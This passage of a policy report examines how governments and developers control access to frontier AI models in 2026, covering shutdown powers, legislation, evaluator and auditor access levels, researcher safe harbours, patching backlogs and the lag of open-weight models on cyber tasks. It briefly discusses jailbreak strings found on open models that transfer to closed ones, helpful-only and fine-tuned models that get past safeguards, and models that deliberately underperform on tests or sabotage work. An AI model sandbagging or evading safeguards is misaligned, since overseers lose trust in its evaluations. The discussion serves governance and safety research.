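The dispute depends on whether a developer could refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-week limited release costs it $50 million and a forced shutdown would cost $500 million. Complying is cheaper if the developer thinks refusing carries more than a 10% chance of a shutdown. After 12 June a developer could reasonably believe that, even if no official made a threat. We can't tell whether this is why OpenAI agreed, because it also had safety reasons for a phased release. But a request puts pressure on a developer when the government making it has just forced a competitor's models offline.

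Secrecy makes abuse harder to rule out. The Center described a hypothetical administration that gave one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refused the other. It did not allege that this had happened, and it accepted that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. But the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's separate designation as a security risk. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much that dispute, rather than security, influenced the June decision.

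### What security experts thought of the risk

Many cybersecurity experts rejected the factual case for the shutdown. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He told reporters that any risks he found were also present in other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the letter took a useful tool away from defenders while attackers still had plenty of alternatives.

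This objection is serious, but Stamos was judging what that research had shown, which doesn't settle what a skilled attacker could do with every safeguard removed. Ten days before the letter, Anthropic had said that its safeguards were not robust enough for it to give everyone Mythos-level capabilities. A public summary of the government's evidence would have helped people judge whether the bypass unlocked all of those capabilities, which would have been dangerous, or produced only what other models could already do.

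### What the companies want

An OpenAI executive told Politico that no specific lab should make these decisions "unilaterally" and that OpenAI would push for mandatory evaluations. The company's proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, would turn state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and stop states from adding their own. It would also strengthen CAISI as the main government body for testing frontier models.

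Just Security suggests that large developers may like this kind of partnership because it gives them the authority of the state and keeps competitors out. Complaints from smaller laboratories lend this some support. But OpenAI's complaint in June shows that a company can be close to the government and still dislike the results.

### Jay Clayton's task force

In late September, the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

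Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, wrote that at their first meeting the members commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. One of Clayton's deputies will build a system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Companies still have no published definition of a delay and no stated penalty, so they face much the same uncertainty as in June. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but courts can't enforce a moral obligation.

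### How the European Union and the United Kingdom get access

The European Commission has a legal right to examine the most capable models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to give its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. It can fine a company that refuses, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. These powers are still too new for anyone to know how well they work.

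The UK relies on AI developers' cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements, often before release, but no law obliges a developer to take part and the institute cannot block a release. The arrangement depends on the institute's technical reputation and the developers' goodwill. It has given British testers early access without years of lawmaking, but a developer could withdraw at any time.

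Both arrangements also depend on the US government. The June letter required a licence for access by any foreign person, which on its face would have included British or European government testers. If the Commission demanded access while such a letter was in force, an American developer might have to break either European or American law. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch". Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open.

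### What Congress could do

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but thinks a proper process has to resolve five questions. The table compares US practice since June, the FRONTIER Act (the main bill in Congress) and the EU's AI Act on these questions.

| Question | US practice since June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Those trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Those presumed or designated to carry systemic risk |
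| How long can a restriction last? | No published limit | 45 days at first, then 90, renewable after a new finding | No fixed limit |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen under unpublished criteria | Not addressed | Mostly the developer's choice |
| How can a developer object? | By suing over a letter; no formal route for a "request" | A hearing, then the federal courts | The EU's courts |
| What does the public learn? | Mostly what companies announce | Redacted audits and reports on new models | Summaries of some safety documents |

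Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and it went to two House committees. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. A developer that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day.

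The bill would not necessarily have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 19 days, well within the first 45. But Anthropic would have received written reasons and could have demanded a hearing. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some help that is already publicly available, so evidence like Stamos's could have mattered.

The events of June show two gaps in the bill. First, it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Faisal reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that level. If Fable 5 was one of them, the emergency power would not apply to it. Second, the bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who cited a different ground, such as foreign military intelligence, could argue that an export-control letter was still allowed.

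Earlier Senate proposals gave more of the work to the government. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. Another, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have given the Energy Department a central role. It too used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the Energy Secretary could have changed the definition only with Congress's approval. That would have prevented officials from quietly widening their own powers, but Congress would have had to act every time advances in the technology made the threshold outdated.

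### Private verifiers with a public licence

The FRONTIER Act gives most of the routine checking to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework and precautions were adequate, and would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

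King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this the bill's greatest strength because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date, and verifiers could recruit people who would never take a government job. He also found a loophole. A developer needs a verifier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a research company that spent $12 billion but sold almost nothing would be exempt. The bill allows officials only to raise the threshold for training operations, and King would let them lower it too.

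King expects competition to make verifiers better, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But a developer may not want a strict one either, and it would choose and pay its own verifier, much as employers in New York choose the auditors of their hiring software. U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would partly address this by requiring a verifier to certify that it had no conflicts of interest and to disclose any limits on what the developer let it see. A government auditor would also report on verifiers' independence every year. It would be safer still if the Commerce Department assigned the verifier and collected the fee, so that a strict verifier did not risk losing its client.

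However, verifiers would judge a company's precautions as a whole rather than decide who gets access, so a security researcher whom the company wrongly rejected could not appeal to them.

### A body for access decisions

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. That body works because the law makes most brokers join it, and because the Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI version based only on a voluntary accord would lack both the legal requirement to join and the outside oversight. If the companies that signed the accord also wrote the access rules, the result would be close to company control.

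Shevlane's shared hosting body would be more independent. Researchers could apply to it once instead of to each company, and developers could no longer turn away competitors or critics for commercial reasons. But thieves who broke in could steal several companies' weights at once. Developers would also be reluctant to hand their most valuable property to an organisation that served their competitors.

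A body that decided on access without hosting the models would avoid much of this risk. Developers would keep the weights and handle ordinary applications, while the body published the criteria and heard appeals. It could also choose the trusted partners for early access, taking advice from the NSA on threats but not giving officials the final say over who was chosen. The government would keep the power to impose emergency restrictions, because a committee that meets once a month could not respond quickly enough to an attack. Those restrictions should come with written reasons, an expiry date and a right to challenge them in court. The body would need legal powers, since developers could otherwise ignore decisions they disliked.

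## How much access do outside researchers and auditors need?

Structured access can keep dangerous abilities away from some users and also let outsiders check a model they are not allowed to copy. Without it, mainly the developer's own staff test a restricted model, and the developer wants to sell it. Trusted access programmes do little about this, because they let a security engineer use a model but not examine how it works or how the company tested it.

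### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the kinds of access a developer could give an evaluator who wants to know, for example, whether a new model would help someone attack a power grid. It covers what each kind of access adds and what could leak.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers. One harmful answer proves that the model will help with a harmful request, but harmless answers are much weaker evidence that it won't. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answers, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. A service that receives ten million such requests a day could still give thousands of harmful answers, and attackers don't choose their requests at random. Black-box access reveals the least about the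 model, although a dishonest evaluator could use the answers to train another model (distillation).

The developer can also show the probability the model gives to each possible next token, which lets the evaluator measure rare behaviour. If the model gives probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5% to the first three tokens of a harmful reply, it will start that way about once in 1,000 attempts, and the evaluator can calculate this without running thousands of attempts. But the probabilities also reveal something about the model's design. A model might compute the probabilities for 100,000 tokens from an internal list of only 8,000 numbers, and someone who collects enough complete sets of probabilities can work out how long that list is.

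When a model refuses a request, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have done the task. A "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, lets the evaluator test this. It shows what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards, but a dishonest evaluator could use it for a real attack.

Fine-tuning lets evaluators test what the model could do after a little more training. It can bring back abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed but did not remove. This testing matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or when thieves might steal the weights. The evaluator's training examples would be useful to an attacker, so they also need protection.

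Evaluators can learn more from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while working on a request. These may help them notice that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which would not be clear from its answers. Evaluators can also use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the result, to search for successful attacks much faster than by guessing. But activations and gradients can reveal the model's weights. In the simplest case, if a model multiplies an input of 2 by a secret weight and gets 6, anyone who sees both numbers can work out that the weight is 3.

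With the full weights, an evaluator can do all of this without the developer watching, and repeat a test years after the developer has retired the model. But the evaluator also has a working copy of the model, so the developer has to trust the evaluator completely.

Outside researchers and auditors can learn things from documents about training that they can't learn from the model alone, such as whether its training data covered attacks on power grids and whether the company ran its own tests properly. But these documents could also show a competitor how to build the model or an attacker where the safety filters are weak.

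### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager studied which of these levels researchers use and which they lack in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They collected 66 AI safety papers, starting with the publications of five AI organisations since 2020 and adding papers that cited them. They recorded how the researchers accessed the models they studied, and interviewed 12 researchers.

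Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 relied only on models that the researchers or their employer had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. None of the 19 papers on making models behave as intended or the 25 on how models work internally relied only on an API. Researchers in those fields used their employer's models or open-weight ones.

Published papers can't show which projects researchers gave up, but the interviews gave some idea. Seven of the 12, all mainly academics, said that access strongly influenced which projects they pursued. Eight complained about missing information. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a particular kind of training, then learned that the developer had probably not used it.

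Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers offer a "research API" that provides output probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about each model, and groups of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Old model versions would stay available so that others could repeat experiments. Trusted researchers would get more sensitive access, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide on each project.

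Twelve interviews is a small number, and the choice of papers favoured company research. The interviewees also thought that outputs were enough for many 2023 tests, though they expected this to change as models improved.

### Whether outputs are enough for an audit

A few months later, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors already needed more access. One reason is that an auditor who sees only outputs can't study a system's parts separately. If a service blocks a request about power grids, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a filter stopped the answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

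Casper and colleagues used sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate the value of access to a model's internals. An auditor could ask the same question as a liberal and as a conservative and compare the answers, but would have to do this for every topic. With access to the activations, the auditor could instead check whether the model represents the user's politics at all, because if it doesn't, it can't adapt its answers to them. This would be stronger evidence, but only if the auditor's tools can reliably find such information. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that these tools were imperfect.

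They also pointed out that some of the best attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open ones. Researchers had used the internals of an open model to find a string of text that defeated its safeguards, and the same string worked on the closed models. An auditor without internal access may therefore be weaker than an attacker with a good open-weight model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box tests. They work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and measure what the system does in practice. But the paper presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when auditors need more, so its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mostly about emphasis.

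Later experiments supported deeper access, at least for open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues cite several in which researchers with access to a model's internals found harmful behaviour that tests of its outputs had missed. But they found no case of an outside evaluator using such full access on a closed model. The benefit for closed models is unproven, partly because their developers have not let outside evaluators test it.

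### How much time and access evaluators have had

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. A few had early or deeper access under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when these evaluators tested and what they published. Some companies did not name their evaluators.

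Anthropic also gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They have to rely on existing tests and rarely have time to design new ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

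Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and where they were weak. METR has seen the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, which can help show whether the model could not do a task or held back. OpenAI also told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, which was useful, though METR could not check this itself.

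Outsiders also can't test a model they don't know about. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing gap between the models a company's employees use and the ones available to outside safety researchers. Its author mainly worries that outsiders will lack the AI labour they need for their own safety research. The gap also affects testing, since Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026.

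### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice tells its signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most advanced models, in a passage that AI Frontiers quotes. Charnock and colleagues explain the main terms:

- Evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most tests.
- Where appropriate, the company must provide the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), training data and earlier test results.
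- For monitoring after release, evaluators must get the versions with the fewest safeguards, together with the models' written reasoning.

Several companies would have had to change their habits to meet the first of these terms, since 20 business days is about four times what the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got. The depth of access is less clear, because the Code requires only that it be "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels:

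| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Adds output probabilities and fine-tuning | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, details of safeguards | Adds detailed test methods | Adds full test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
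| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the evaluators' results |

Charnock and colleagues match Level 1 to the Code's standard of best practice, Level 2 to the state of the art and Level 3 to something more innovative, with Level 1 as the minimum. But the Code's preamble, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". So for a new frontier model, the Code seems to point to Level 2, which Charnock and colleagues consider "clearly within reach". They acknowledge that the wording allows other readings.

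According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid outside evaluation by showing either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. The think tank interface proposed allowing only the second exemption, and only after a four-week search. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to claim that no suitable evaluator exists, although the company would still choose its own.

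### Four levels of assurance

An audit of one model can also miss risks elsewhere in the company. The public version may be well protected while staff use a stronger model with fewer safeguards, or the company may change a filter soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

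| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, company records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
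| 3: high | Several years | All models, staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommended Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, but they estimated that Level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They said the first Level 1 audits included METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

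The costs are rough guesses, and some contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI and could gain from more demand for audits. But the scale is useful because it makes an auditor state what the audit could not have found. A reader who sees "Level 1" knows the auditor largely trusted the company.

### Developers' objections and ways to look inside safely

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to grant access. An evaluator could leak the weights or a list of weaknesses in the filters, and one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Helping evaluators also takes time from engineers who may be busy preparing a release. And if the developer keeps changing the model during a 20-day test, the evaluator may assess a version that nobody will use.

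Casper and colleagues answered that companies already trust their own employees with these secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire them. Auditors could sign similar confidentiality agreements and work at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. The comparison has limits because model weights, unlike a reactor, can be carried out of the building on a storage device.

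A company can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and running the auditor's experiments there. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project led by Northeastern University, shows how this can work. A researcher writes code that reads or changes a model's activations and sends it to the project's computers, which run the experiment and return the results. But the project hosts open-weight models for researchers who can't afford the hardware, so it doesn't have to protect any secrets.

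With a closed model, the company would also have to check that the results don't reveal the weights. It could let auditors write their code on a mock model and then run the finished code on the real one. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought researchers could map what happens inside a model without seeing the actual numbers, but another expected even this to reveal a lot about the model's design.

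Evaluators sometimes have secrets too, such as test questions that the developer should not see in advance, and questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves. In a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read, the company supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the three organisations had used only small models that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools still need to become more efficient for large models.

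The objection about cost is weaker for the largest companies. A $1 million Level 2 audit would cost a company with $5 billion in annual revenue 0.02% of that revenue. The same audit would take a much larger share of a small developer's revenue. The work also falls on the few employees who know the model well. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate it.

Even with these tools, a company and an auditor have to agree on which risks justify which precautions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, offers a matrix that matches types of access to risks and recommends that access expire after a set time. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a May meeting with about 40 experts, reports that the field still had no shared working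 definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards.

### Protection for testers without an invitation

Many useful findings come from people no company has hired. They test public models, often by trying to make them misbehave, which the terms of service usually forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during such research. In one case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without explanation, costing the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

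Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests its model in good faith, reports flaws promptly and avoids harming users. The tester would usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, such as 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend such testers and would restore any of their accounts it suspended by mistake.

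A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. Suspensions are harder to get right, because the company has to act before it knows who is honest. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse. They also objected to policies under which the company alone decides what counts as good faith.

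Their evidence came partly from informal discussions among colleagues, and it describes company policies in early 2024. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some safety research after seeing a draft. Brundage and colleagues later supported safe harbours too, provided that auditors follow established good practice. But a safe harbour helps only people who can already use the model. A promise from Anthropic not to suspend accounts would not have helped anyone who could not get access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

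Companies also run research programmes, which often offer free credits. The credits pay for more queries but don't necessarily let researchers examine the model's internals. Longpre and colleagues found that people with contacts at a company seemed to have better chances of being accepted, and that some applicants never got an answer. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that policymakers create an independently run programme instead, and that companies give researchers faster appeals.

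Testers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. One trick may defeat the safeguards of five companies' models, and the tester may now have to contact all five. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres like those for software flaws. A tester would fill in one standard form and tag it, and the centre would send it to everyone who follows that tag. For example, Meta could follow reports on one of its Llama models, and a government agency could follow all reports related to cybersecurity.

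### How the EU gives researchers access to platform data

The EU already has a scheme in which companies do not choose which researchers get access to their data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for internal data from these services to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content.

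National regulators vet applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator in the platform's home country approves an application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The article sets no fee or grant, so the platform broadly has to pay to prepare the data, and researchers have to fund their own studies.

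The platform has 15 days to object, and it can do so only if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. A researcher the regulator turns down generally has to challenge the decision under national law.

| | Platform data under Article 40 | Evaluation under the Code of Practice | Company research programmes |
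|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the researcher? | A national regulator | The company, which must pick someone qualified and independent | The company |
| Who pays? | The platform for the data, the researcher for the study | Usually the company | The company, often through credits |
| What if the company refuses? | The regulator decides | The AI Office can question whether the company has met its duties | Often no appeal |

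AI companies could work under similar rules. A developer that refused to share activations would have to offer an alternative, such as running the researcher's code on its own servers, and a regulator would decide whether that was good enough. The regulator would need staff who understand these techniques, and the AI Office is already short of people.

Article 40 would also need broader eligibility rules. The artist who exposed Midjourney's copying did not work for a research organisation, so a regulator applying Article 40's criteria would have had to reject an application from them.

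## How long does restricting access keep a capability contained?

Rules about who gets access matter only while the restricted model can do something that freely available models can't. Other developers usually catch up, so a restriction delays the spread of an ability rather than preventing it. Its value therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and how much defenders fix in that time. A hospital, for example, is safer only if someone repairs the flaws in its software before attackers get a model that can exploit them.

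### What defenders fixed in the first weeks

Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 63 days later, on 9 June. On 22 May, Anthropic published results from its own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 high or critical in severity (hereafter "serious").

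Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 suspected flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as serious. If that rate holds for the rest, about 3,870 of the 6,202 are serious.

| Stage on 22 May | Serious flaws | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | About 3,870 | 100% |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 827 | 21% |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 14% |
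| Patched | 75 | 2% |

The reported flaws include some that only the model had rated, because certain maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a human check.

45 days into Glasswing, maintainers had patched about 2% of the serious flaws. At that pace, they would have patched about 105, or less than 3%, by the time Fable 5 came out.

Slow patching is only part of the explanation. Most maintainers had received no report, because people first had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write it up. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. The 3,870 flaws were spread over more than 1,000 projects, an average of fewer than four each, so a maintainer with that many who fixed them one after another would need less than eight weeks. If every maintainer had received a full report on the first day, 63 days might just have been enough.

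This calculation is optimistic. Some projects have far more than four flaws, and several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The two-week average may also cover only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, which were probably the easier ones.

The pace of repair mattered more here than the length of the restriction. At the May pace, another month of restriction would have added about 50 patches, while doubling the pace over the original 63 days would have added about 105.

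### What the May figures leave out

The biggest omission is the flaws that Anthropic's partners fixed in their own software. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total, but outsiders can't see how many they fixed. If they had fixed half, those 5,000 repairs would far outnumber the 75. Companies can often fix flaws faster than volunteers because they control their own code. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

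Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. It expected many more patches, since most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. However, Anthropic had begun scanning before 7 April, so the 75 patches may represent more than 45 days of work.

The defenders' window also extended past 9 June, because attackers would first have had to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The 63 days are therefore better understood as the shortest plausible window. Later figures can show what defenders did with more time.

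### The backlog in November

By 2 November, Anthropic's public list had grown to 37,966 possible flaws of all severities, with 217 of them marked "fixed", according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous two months, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

The count from VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, makes the results look worse than they were. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares that count with Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and about 4,870 of those reports lacked the "fixed" status. But maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the flaws, including some whose status Anthropic had not updated. That is still only 12% of the reported flaws.

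The backlog was also growing. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counts 1,596 reports received by maintainers as of late May. Between then and early November, Anthropic added about 14,900 possible flaws to its list and reported about 3,500.

Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human checking is the bottleneck. The service sends findings to projects that want them, and many now arrive unchecked, which moves some of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe a security flaw. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

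AI can't yet take over the repairs either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models write patches for six complicated flaws. The models rarely removed every way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause.

A patch protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this risk with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For six recent versions of Firefox, the model produced working attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, for about $1,000 each.

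VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered and found that attackers had exploited only two, which it took as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But attackers have less chance to exploit a flaw that defenders find and repair first, so a successful programme would also produce a low number.

### How large the head start was

How long containment lasts also depends on how far ahead the restricted model was to begin with. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished between finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it, two skills an attacker needs.

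Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, was two to three months ahead. A developer that kept to the old trend would have matched Mythos Preview in about November.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws found at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was subsidising the searches, so the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more. The security company AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already scanned,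 and raised four false alarms.

If Epoch AI is right, the restriction mostly withheld skill at exploiting flaws and a lower rate of false alarms. Attackers could already search for many of the same flaws with other tools. That makes the slow repairs more worrying, because attackers could have found some of the unpatched flaws from the start.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting access stops keeping a capability from attackers once they can download a comparable model, because nobody can monitor or ban the users of a private copy. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months in general ability since January 2026, according to the Epoch AI figure given earlier. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at about three months, so it has not steadily shrunk.

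The gap in hacking is somewhat longer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on computer networks to put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on Epoch AI's combined benchmarks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that an open-weight model had matched one of Anthropic's restricted models for the first time.

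| Measurement | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best models since January 2026 | Frontier models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 (August) | The frontier at the time | 6–7 months |
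| AISI, new simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |

A model that is good at general tasks can still be poor at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July British and American testers gave Kimi K3, an earlier Chinese model, an overall cyber score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. A few months later its successor matched Mythos 5, so one weak result is little evidence of how long the next restriction will last.

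The finding that the two models match rests on a few attempts. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over one simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. This difference is too small to rank them. The networks had no human defenders, so the test doesn't show whether either model could break into a well-protected company.

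These comparisons can also understate how long an ability stays restricted. Suppose a closed model first scores 50% on a test in January, and another scores 60% in August. If the first open model to pass 50% appears in November and scores 60%, it looks three months behind the August model. But for ten months, only closed models could score 50%. *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes measuring the gap this second way, which is closer to what defenders need to know.

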